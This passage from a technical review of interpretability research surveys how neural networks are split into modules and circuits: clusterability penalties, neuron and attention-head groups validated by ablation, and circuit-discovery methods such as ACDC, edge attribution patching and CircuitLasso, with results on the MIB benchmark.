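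How separate do two groups have to be before they specialise? Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks in which they could control this directly. Each network had two halves of 100 neurons, and each half saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or even, so the halves only needed to exchange one bit. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist, the modularity score is

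Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the halves are disconnected.

They measured specialisation in three ways: retraining a narrow output stage to read each digit from each half, finding which weights were needed for each digit, and checking how far each half's activity depended on each digit. On the retraining and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means that fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves were present. On the weight measure, it rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4. A network with Q = 0.35 could have little or no specialisation, although only about 15% of its connections ran between the halves.

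This network differs greatly from an MLP divided into 12 groups, and its halves come from its design rather than a clustering algorithm. Still, if groups can share functions when 15% of connections cross between them, there is little reason to expect them to have separate functions when 70% of the weight crosses between them.

### Training for clusterability

If ordinary training doesn't separate the groups enough, the loss can be changed to encourage separation. Filan and colleagues tried adding the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian to the loss. Low eigenvalues permit a low n-cut, and their gradients are easy to compute. If u is a unit eigenvector of the symmetric form of the Laplacian, the derivative of its eigenvalue with respect to that matrix is uuᵀ.

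They tested this on MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. With pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, while test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, it did not reduce accuracy and lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but the shuffled versions of the penalised networks averaged 8.14. The penalty therefore changed the sizes of the weights without making their arrangement better than random.

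A simpler method, which worked better, gives each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training. It then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average weight the same but raises the share of weight between hidden layers that lies inside the tagged groups from 10% to about 46%. After normal training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary networks, with no loss of accuracy. The method did little for convolutional networks. Because the tags were random, the low n-cut may be left over from the starting weights, and it doesn't show that the network learned a useful way to split the task between groups.

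Modular connections can also emerge without anyone assigning neurons to groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a training penalty based on neural noise that grows with a neuron's activity. The trained networks formed visible clusters of neurons with shared inputs. The nonlinearity and biases both seemed essential.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a more direct penalty. For a weight matrix whose inputs and outputs are each divided into k clusters, they define clusterability as

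C = (sum of W_ij² within matching clusters) / (sum of all W_ij²).

With k equal clusters, C would be 1/k by chance. Training minimises the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets how strongly a high C is rewarded. The clusters, usually four, are equal blocks of consecutive neurons, because starting from spectral clusters gave no lasting advantage.

Before this training, spectral clusters were highly enmeshed. With two clusters, C was only about 0.6 for both a CIFAR-10 classifier and Pythia-70m, a small language model. With four, Pythia scored 0.24, slightly below chance, and two epochs of fine-tuning with the penalty raised its score to 0.97. The low scores before training may exaggerate the enmeshment, because the published algorithm clusters inputs and outputs in separate k-means runs and has no step for matching their labels. If the labels don't correspond, even a perfectly modular matrix can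 score badly.

The modular classifier also had smaller circuits. When Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that a class didn't need, the circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 model had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular one. Deleting the penalised connections can't explain a difference this large. The researchers count 1,024 of them among 271,424 parameters. Dividing a 64-by-64 layer into four blocks would leave 3,072 connections between the blocks, but even that is only 1.1% of the parameters.

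The modules did not become more specialised, however. A Gemma model trained on chemistry questions showed no specialisation by topic and performed worse than its ordinary counterpart. According to the main text, one chart for GPT-2 small shows that most examples depend on one or two modules. But an appendix's definition of the bars implies the opposite, that three of the four modules can each handle many examples alone.

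The paper's earlier abstract presented the method as a way to make models easier to interpret, with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The third version concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". The smaller circuits are still an advantage because they leave less to search.

### When can a network be split at all?

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask what a successful split of a classifier would have to achieve. They make one component for each class by removing units from a copy of the network, and predict the class whose component gives the highest score. They count the network as decomposable if the components meet three conditions:

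- **Agreement:** the combined components disagree with the original on at most 10% of the inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change could alter the predicted class.
- **Distinctness:** no two components have an overlap (IoU) above 0.5, measured here on units.
- **Reduction:** every component omits at least 30% of the original units.

The first condition focuses on difficult inputs because a damaged network may still get easy ones right. In practice, these are the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores. The statistical bound applies to inputs selected this way, which may differ from the inputs closest to a decision boundary.

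Only one of the four tested combinations of model and dataset passed. A small BERT language model that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories had 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36, with half of the units removed from each component. The same kind of model failed at sorting news articles into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10. Agreement alone isn't enough to pass. On the encyclopedia task, a standard pruning method disagreed with the original model on only 1% of difficult inputs, but its 14 components were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.994.

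Components that meet the criteria can still be far from modular. The successful components shared many units and were no more distinct than random selections of the same size, since two random halves of a set have an expected overlap of about 0.33. The criteria also do not limit how strongly the units in one component interact with the rest of the original network.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines whether a network can be decomposed, and that image classifiers spread information about each class too widely. Four combinations are few for such a general claim, and the failure to decompose BERT on news articles shows that the task matters too. Suitable components may also exist that their method didn't find. Saha and colleagues failed to separate style from content in an image model by regrouping its neurons, but succeeded by changing coordinates. A network that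 can't be divided into sets of neurons may therefore still have parts that lie along other directions.

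## Neuron groups and head groups in language models

Researchers have sorted the neurons, attention heads and weight matrices of language models into groups in several ways, but they haven't always removed the groups to see what changes. The most thorough search so far, by Shilov and colleagues, found thousands of candidate neuron groups in Llama-3.1 8B and tested them by ablation.

### From prompts to candidate groups

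Half of their 10 million prompts come from educational web pages, and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical text. They add about half a million more from sources such as program code, quiz questions and text in other languages. To find groups, the researchers partition the attribution graph described earlier, which connects neurons that appear together unusually often in the same prompts' top-five lists. They use Leiden with the Constant Potts objective at six resolutions (γ = 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024), then pool the groups from the six runs and drop any with more than 128 neurons.

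The graph leaves out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where attribution is spread over more neurons even on a single prompt. To check the attribution scores, the researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores in that layer included 61% of the known neurons for plain addition and 93% of those for questions about weekdays.

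Because the edge weights are z-scores, the average z-score between a group's members must exceed γ, counting unconnected pairs as zero. If two neurons each make the list on 1,000 of the 10 million prompts, then by the simplified calculation used earlier they must share about 10 prompts to reach a z-score of 32, about 81 to reach 256, and about 324 to reach 1,024. Raising γ therefore gives smaller, tighter groups.

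Seventeen neurons each rank in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. The researchers call these "always on" and remove them from the groups.

### Three ablation tests

The tests use another 10 million prompts from the same mix. For each prompt, the researchers consider only groups with at least one neuron on that prompt's lists. They choose a set S of layers that contain the group's neurons, set some neurons in S to zero at the last token, and measure the KL divergence between the original and the altered next-token probabilities. A group passes on a prompt if three things hold for the same S:

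- Necessity: removing the group's neurons in S gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: removing all MLP neurons in S except the always-on ones also gives at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: removing all MLP neurons in S except the group and the always-on ones gives at most 0.2.

If the model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means about 82%. Layer necessity is required because sufficiency would otherwise be too easy to pass. If the layers in S barely matter on some prompt, the model can make the same prediction with almost all of their neurons removed, whichever few remain.

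### The word after "an"

The six neurons that favour vowels after "an" belong to one of these groups. Each is in a different layer, between layer 2 and layer 14. The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". This shows that the group is specific to "an", but not that it matters on most prompts ending in "an". To test this, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and tested just the six neurons.

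| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All MLP neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons, so in the last row ten neurons achieve the same result as all of them. Removing six random neurons has almost no effect on most prompts. On the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", removing the six changes the top prediction from "essential" (75%) to "crucial" (33%), which makes sense in context but is ungrammatical after "an".

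Removing only the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly every neuron in the same layers, including the six. This is probably because other neurons in these layers make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six has little effect on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the rest of the phrase already makes "example" likely. Ablating each subset of the six shows that they can also largely replace one another.

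### How much the groups explain

The 10.3% coverage mentioned earlier includes every held-out prompt on which some group passes all three tests for at least one layer. The table shows how coverage falls under stricter requirements.

| Layers that one group must cover | Largest group allowed | Prompts covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
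| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

With thousands of groups and many choices of S, the method has many chances on each prompt to find a group that passes by luck. The shuffled baseline from the earlier one-million-prompt comparison accounts for this because it keeps each group's size and layers. The shuffled groups cover only about 3% of prompts, and some of them probably pass because they include one very influential neuron.

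Shilov and colleagues say that a group "explains" a prompt when it passes, but the explanation is partial. The group can replace the other MLP neurons in the chosen layers, at the last token, without changing the prediction much. The attention heads, the MLPs in all other layers and everything at earlier tokens still run normally. In the "an" example, 26 of the 32 MLPs are untouched. So these groups are far from standalone circuits, and a prompt that counts as explained at one layer may depend on 31 other MLPs that remain unexplained. For the other 89.7% of prompts, there may be no small group, or the search may have missed it.

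The tests also don't identify what a group does. To find out, the researchers gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, examples of predictions with and without each of 5,281 groups, and had it choose a label for each group. It put 42% of the groups under common phrases, such as "each other". Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the labelled groups explain, while retrieval and computation accounted for 3.7% and 2.9%. Many groups have very narrow effects. For example, removing two neurons raises the probability of "fractions" from 21% to 74%. The researchers warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad, so the shares for each label are rough.

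### Grouping neurons and texts together

Other methods start from activity instead of attribution. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divide the neurons and the input texts into K modules at the same time, so that each module has a set of neurons U_k and a set of texts S_k. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. Let A_ij be the average size of neuron i's normalised activation on text j. The method maximises

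L = ξ · B, with B = K / Σ 1/(|U_k| · |S_k|),

where ξ is the average of A_ij over all pairs whose neuron and text are in the same module. B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, counting a module's size as its neurons times its texts.

Without B, the method could get a high score from one huge module and several tiny ones. But B penalizes uneven modules heavily. With 100 neurons, 100 texts and two equal modules, B is 2,500. If one module has 90 neurons and 90 texts and the other has 10 of each, B is about 198, so this split would need an average activation nearly 13 times as high to score better. Like a balanced cut, the objective will tend to break up a large function or enlarge a small one.

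The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering such as k-means. Keeping the texts fixed, it moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. Then it does the same for the texts, and it repeats both steps until a full round moves nothing. No move lowers L, and when the algorithm stops, no single move can raise it. Moving many neurons at once might still give a much better partition, and the paper gives no bound on how much better.

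On a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters and K = 10, this method reached an L about 50% higher than the best of five standard clustering methods, which isn't surprising because the others don't optimise L. A more independent check used a simple classifier to predict each text's category from the average activation of the ten neuron groups. The classifier was right 75.4% of the time with this method's groups, compared with 73.4% for the best standard method. Its accuracy was only 64.9% for the method with the second-highest L, which is worse than for k-means, so a higher L doesn't reliably give more informative modules.

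With ten modules, Yu and colleagues find one that seems to concern algorithmic programming, and with 20 they find narrower ones for debugging and for system programming. They don't report removing these modules, though, and a neuron can be active on programming texts without helping the model to write code. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, the resulting groups did no better in ablation tests than shuffled ones, which is a good reason to treat modules based only on activity as hypotheses.

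*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also starts from neuron outputs, but it includes an intervention. It finds networks of neurons using independent component analysis, a technique used in brain imaging to separate mixed signals into statistically independent sources. Masking certain key networks, typically with less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired the model, which is evidence that those networks matter to its performance. Showing that each network has its own function would also require evidence that masking different networks damages different abilities.

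### Groups of attention heads

Wang groups GPT-2 small's attention heads by the couplings described earlier, which are computed from the weights alone. About half of all head pairs are coupled more strongly than chance, so the graph keeps only connections that are unusually strong compared with those of the same kind and the same distance in layers. Of 28,512 candidate connections, 1,051 pass this test, which limits the expected share of false ones to 5%. Two heads can be connected through queries, keys and values, and the edge weight is the number of these connections. The largest connected part of the graph has 133 of the 144 heads and 717 edges. Louvain divides it into five groups of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity score Q of 0.283.

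That score is weak evidence by itself. A formula that Reichardt and Bornholdt published in 2006 gives a best Q of about 0.28 for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 equally weighted edges. The comparison is rough because the formula doesn't account for varying edge weights or for the lack of connections between heads in the same layer.

The groups' stability is more encouraging, because a random graph usually has many very different partitions with similar scores. Wang ran Louvain with ten random seeds and compared the first partition with the others using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. The average was 0.84 and the lowest was 0.67.

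The best evidence comes from ablating the group of 30 heads. It includes all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Fixing the outputs of the 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the group includes other heads that matter for copying.

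The loss on ordinary text also rose by 0.51, so the damage wasn't confined to copying. Wang tested only this group, because its function was known in advance, so the other four groups are untested descriptions. The result is clear in GPT-2 medium (93.4% against 2.0%) but harder to interpret in some other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, disabling random sets of heads from outside the group removed 63.5% of the advantage. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, too many to be a useful description of the mechanism.

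Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, groups heads by activity and then runs a similar ablation. A head counts as active on a prompt if its largest attention weight is above its own median. Xu estimates how strongly each pair of heads tends to be active together, given the activity of all the others, and applies spectral clustering. Each test removes one group and compares the resulting damage with the damage from removing five random sets of heads of the same size.

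In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, the groups passed all four tests, though one result was weak. OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many expert MLPs, failed. On ordinary text its heads formed no recognisable groups until Xu sorted the prompts by which experts they used. In one of the resulting sets, the clusters matched known types of head better than under any of ten random sortings, by about three standard deviations. But removing the chosen group of 22 heads improved the model's predictions, so a group can be statistically real without being useful on the prompts tested. The loss fell by 0.65 on the prompts where Xu had found the group and by 1.25 on the rest.

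The choice of measure matters too. In Pythia 1B, removing a group of nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00, a difference of 52 standard deviations from the random sets, but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers make up for most of the damage. A simpler explanation is possible, because lowering every token's logit equally changes no probabilities. The small change in loss implies that most of the drop was shared by all tokens. Accuracy, which is better evidence here, fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.

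### Groups tied to cognitive skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, work with larger units. Their "modules" are single weight matrices, seven per layer, in Llama 2 and two related models. They used GPT-3.5 to label questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills each question requires, from a list of 53 that includes working memory, planning and empathy. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset. A matrix counts as important for a dataset if it keeps most of its weights and the model's accuracy changes little. Combining the skill labels with the pruning results links skills to matrices. Two matrices are strongly connected if they are important for the same skills.

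The groups of matrices differ in their mix of skills, partly because the edges are derived from the skill profiles. The researchers also clustered the skills by whether they rely on the same matrices. These clusters matched four standard categories, such as memory and language, no better than chance.

They intervened by fine-tuning rather than ablation. They trained only the matrices in one group on datasets that matched its skills, and compared this with training a random selection of the same size. The group's weights changed more, but accuracy was not clearly higher, and training all the matrices worked best. This is evidence against using the groups to choose what to fine-tune. It is weaker evidence about what the groups already do, because fine-tuning tests where a model can learn a skill, not which parts it currently uses. The random matrices were also of the same types as the group's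 and only a layer or two away, so they may have had similar roles.

### Choices that change the groups

The resolution γ has a large effect. In the study by Shilov and colleagues, the best single value of γ covers 5.7% of prompts, the best two cover 8.1%, and all six values together cover 10.3%. Trying 14 values raises this only to 10.4%. Since different mechanisms seem to show up at different resolutions, it makes sense to pool groups from several runs and use ablation to decide which to keep. Without an ablation test, there is little reason to prefer 10 modules to 20.

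Pooling also relaxes the rule that each neuron belongs to one group. A neuron that serves two behaviours can join different groups at different resolutions, though never two at the same one. The method of Yu and colleagues assigns each neuron to a single group, but they suggest using activations afterwards to find other modules it takes part in. If a group fails a sufficiency test, it is worth checking whether the partition put a shared neuron in another group.

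Random seeds matter most for claims about where a group ends. All five induction heads fall in the same group in all ten of Wang's runs, so that finding is reliable, but some other heads change groups. Bhandari and colleagues ran Louvain 100 times and merged the results according to how often each pair of matrices landed in the same group. Merging makes the result more stable, but it produces a single partition even when the runs disagree badly, so the level of agreement is worth reporting too.

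The choice of prompts may matter even more. In OLMo 1B, Xu's repeated-pattern prompts gave a group of five heads in the first layer, while ordinary text gave a group of ten in the first two layers, and only two heads are in both groups. Shilov and colleagues also found their groups sensitive to the data. An edge requires five shared appearances, which a behaviour that is rare in the prompts may never produce. Their 10.3% applies to a mix that is half educational web pages, and could change with a different mix. Wang's groups come from the weights, so they don't depend on prompts. The ablation result does, because the 94.7% is for copying random tokens.

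## Extracting the circuit for one behaviour

Circuit extraction starts from one behaviour and tries to discard everything in the network that isn't needed for that behaviour, whereas a partition puts every unit into a group, whatever the unit does.

### Setting up the search

Before running any search, a researcher has to choose:

1. A task set, which is a collection of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour.
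2. A contrasting input for each prompt, with the relevant fact changed and as little else as possible.
3. A metric, such as the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the contrasting one.
4. A granularity, such as edges between attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons.
5. A stopping rule, which is either a size budget ("at most 1% of edges") or a tolerance for how far the output may drift.

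The contrast between the two inputs largely determines which computation the circuit captures. If a component has the same value on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, so the search will discard it. An IOI circuit can therefore omit the parts that recognise the need for a name, because both prompts call for one. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing one of the names with a random one would change the task to choosing the right name over a random one.

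Good contrasts are hard to make outside a few standard tasks, because a spreadsheet of questions and answers doesn't include matching corrupted questions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, calls this the practical bottleneck that has largely confined the field to those tasks.

### Greedy edge removal

The best-known search algorithm is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works as follows:

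1. Start with the whole computation graph, and store every component's value on the corrupted input.
2. Visit the components in order, from the output back towards the input.
3. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace the edge's value with its corrupted value.
4. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's output, usually by KL divergence.
5. If the increase is below a threshold, remove the edge for good, so that it carries the corrupted value from then on. Otherwise restore it.

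This takes up to one forward pass per edge for each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the usual graph, so a run on 1,000 prompts could need 32 million forward passes.

In an early test, ACDC searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later end year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and Conmy and colleagues report that earlier manual work had found all 68. The resulting circuit included all five component types in the manual one. After running ACDC, researchers still have to work out what the components do.

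### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate tests with one calculation. Suppose an edge carries the vector e on the clean input and e′ on the corrupted input. Let g(t) be the metric L when the edge carries e + t(e′ − e) and everything upstream of it runs on the clean input. The exact effect of patching the edge is g(1) − g(0). If g is close to a straight line, its slope at the start is enough to estimate the effect:

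g(1) − g(0) ≈ g′(0) = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e,

where the derivative comes from the clean run.

The estimate takes little compute because a component's input is the sum of the values on its incoming edges. The derivative is therefore the same for every edge entering that component, and one backward pass computes it for all components. Two forward passes give every e and e′. Scoring every edge in the graph therefore takes three passes per prompt pair, or 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes for 1,000 pairs.

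The estimate can fail badly when a unit is saturated. Suppose a unit outputs its input up to a maximum of 1, and its input is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the input lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP can also overestimate an effect when the slope is steep at the clean value and flattens out towards the corrupted one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP's scores with exact patching and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with EAP's scores about twice as large as the true effects.

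Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the example, the slope is 1 while the unit's input is between 0 and 1, and 0 while it is between 1 and 3. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct effect of −1. With only a few points, the answer is approximate. Five evenly spaced points give −0.6, and 20 give −0.9.

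The two common versions are EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. EAP-IG-inputs moves the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model) from corrupted to clean and recomputes all later values from them. This takes about as much compute as running EAP once per point. EAP-IG-activations moves the internal values of each layer separately, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. With five points on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, EAP-IG-activations takes about 60 times as much compute as EAP, while EAP-IG-inputs takes about five times as much.

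These methods also differ in how they treat redundant parts. In the OR network from the first section, neurons A and B both have the value 2 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and either one alone can switch on neuron C. The table shows how large an effect on C each method assigns to A and B, assuming that both change steadily as the embeddings move.

| Method | A | B | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
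| Exact patching, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| EAP-IG-inputs, with many points | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |
| ACDC, testing A first | 0 | 1 | B |

Suppose either of two neurons, A and B, is enough to produce the behaviour. Exact patching correctly measures that corrupting either one alone has no effect, so it leaves both out, and the resulting circuit doesn't work. ACDC keeps B because A is already corrupted when it tests B. EAP-IG-inputs also avoids the problem, because moving the embeddings between their clean and corrupted values changes A and B together.

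Attribution only gives scores, so the researcher still has to build a circuit from them. The simplest rule keeps the N edges with the highest scores, which can leave edges that have no path to the output. Another rule starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that feeds a component already in the circuit.

### Learning which edges to keep

Another approach trains a set of switches. In Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues' *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, each edge has a mask value m between 0 and 1, and carries

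m·e + (1 − m)·e′.

Gradient descent adjusts the masks while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss rewards agreement with the full model and penalises the number of edges kept. After training, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1. Each training step needs a forward and a backward pass, regardless of the number of edges, but memory use can be a problem. Mueller and colleagues found a related mask method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), impractical on their larger models because of its memory use. Edge Pruning has nevertheless worked on a model with 13 billion parameters.

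DiscoGP looks for standalone circuits, so a removed edge carries zero instead of a corrupted value. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each edge e has a learnable number l, and training computes

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / T),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and T controls how close s tends to be to 0 or 1. The randomness makes training try an uncertain edge both on and off. The forward pass rounds s to 0 or 1, so the model always runs with a real circuit, while the backward pass uses the gradient of the unrounded s.

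DiscoGP's loss has terms for fidelity to the task, sparsity (the average of σ(l) over all edges) and completeness. The completeness term penalises circuits whose removal leaves a network that can still do the task.

### Sparse regression

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do without interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the components' activations on many inputs and predicts each component from earlier ones by linear regression. If X holds the activations and A the coefficients, it minimises

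‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the remaining ones are the circuit's edges. Fixing the coefficients from later components to earlier ones at zero rules out loops. Each input needs one forward pass and no backward pass.

CircuitLasso was tested on 17 cases from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. The error below is the number of edges that differ between the recovered circuit and the true one.

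| Method | Average error | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and takes a third of the time. A nonlinear version lowered the error to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Speed matters more with SAE features, which can number in the tens of thousands per layer. For a task on Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso selected features in 107 seconds, while SHIFT, which uses interventions, took 908 seconds.

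The regression can't distinguish influence from correlation. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and attribute it to the two ideas often appearing in the same sentence. They also acknowledge that their method, unlike mask methods, does not optimise faithfulness directly. Testing the finished circuit with an intervention is therefore essential. They ran ablations on their GPT-2 circuits, with results similar to SHIFT's.

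### Results on a common benchmark

Comparisons published before 2025 used different tasks and ablations, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) standardises the prompts, the contrasting inputs and the metric. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from ARC.

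MIB measures faithfulness f for circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It summarises the results in two scores. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve of f and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better.

The table gives CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues and from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports a 2025 competition on the benchmark. A dash means there is no result.

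| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
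| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.04 | – | – |
| Integer programming | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning. The integer-programming entry discards edges whose scores change sign when the training prompts are resampled, reserves a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and then chooses the edges by solving an optimisation problem. It does well on IOI but badly on colour questions with Llama, which had only 110 training examples.

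Exact patching does worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer prompts and because it tests each edge alone, the weakness shown in the OR example. Scoring whole nodes instead of edges also does poorly (0.38 for GPT-2 small on IOI), because keeping a node adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

A low CMD score is weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits, because half of the range it covers consists of circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges. A method that recovered none of the behaviour with up to 2% of the edges, and all of it from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of 0.034, close to the scores for IOI on GPT-2 small. In that model's graph, 2% is about 650 edges, so the faithfulness curve itself is a better guide for anyone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

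A different problem with CPR is that a circuit can score above 1, which is what the full model would score. For IOI on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.85 and the hybrid ensemble scores 2.43. These circuits push the output towards the right name more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that push against it. High scores are useful for finding what supports an answer, but they don't measure how faithful a circuit is to the model.

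More recent results don't settle which attribution method is best. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that integrated gradients lower the CMD on multiple-choice questions from 0.13 to 0.05 for Llama-3.2-1B, whereas in the table they raise it for the larger Llama. On MIB's Llama tasks, Arora and colleagues found that RelP, Jafari and colleagues' 2025 alternative to ordinary gradients, works well for edges between these large components too. The choice of ablation can matter more than the choice of method. EAP's score for IOI on GPT-2 small worsens from 0.03 to 0.29 when EAP uses averages to find the circuit but the benchmark tests it with patched values.

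### Single prompts and images

A circuit for IOI covers thousands of similar sentences. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for a circuit that explains the model's answer to a single prompt, using questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is harder because noise in the edge scores can't be averaged out over many prompts. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than random selection.

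A circuit scores 1 if it matches the model's performance on the prompt, and 0 if the gap is at least as large as the change in the model's performance when the prompt is corrupted. The method takes nine paraphrases of the question, uses EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, and keeps the circuit that scores best on the original. On MMLU, these circuits averaged about 0.6 with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total), while plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges to reach that score.

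Small circuits therefore existed, but the ones EAP-IG found were 40 times as large. However, choosing the best of ten circuits on the same prompt used for the final score favours circuits that score well by chance. In one IOI example with circuits of 500 edges, 66 edges appeared in every circuit. This is some evidence of a common mechanism, but most of each circuit could still vary.

Gradient methods do much worse than greedy removal on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues adapt ACDC to these models. For the corrupted input, they replace the object in the photograph with plausible background. To reduce the number of edges, they let all the heads in a layer share one set of incoming edges. They search for a separate circuit for each class, using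 128 images.

On a ViT-B classifier, the circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found by greedy removal kept almost all of the accuracy with under 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP was barely better than random. Greedy removal probably does better because it measures each edge's effect after the earlier removals, while EAP and EAP-IG score all the edges before removing any. The test measures accuracy only on images of the target class, so a circuit that favoured that class on every image would also pass. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by combining circuits for two classes and showing that the combined circuit can distinguish the two.

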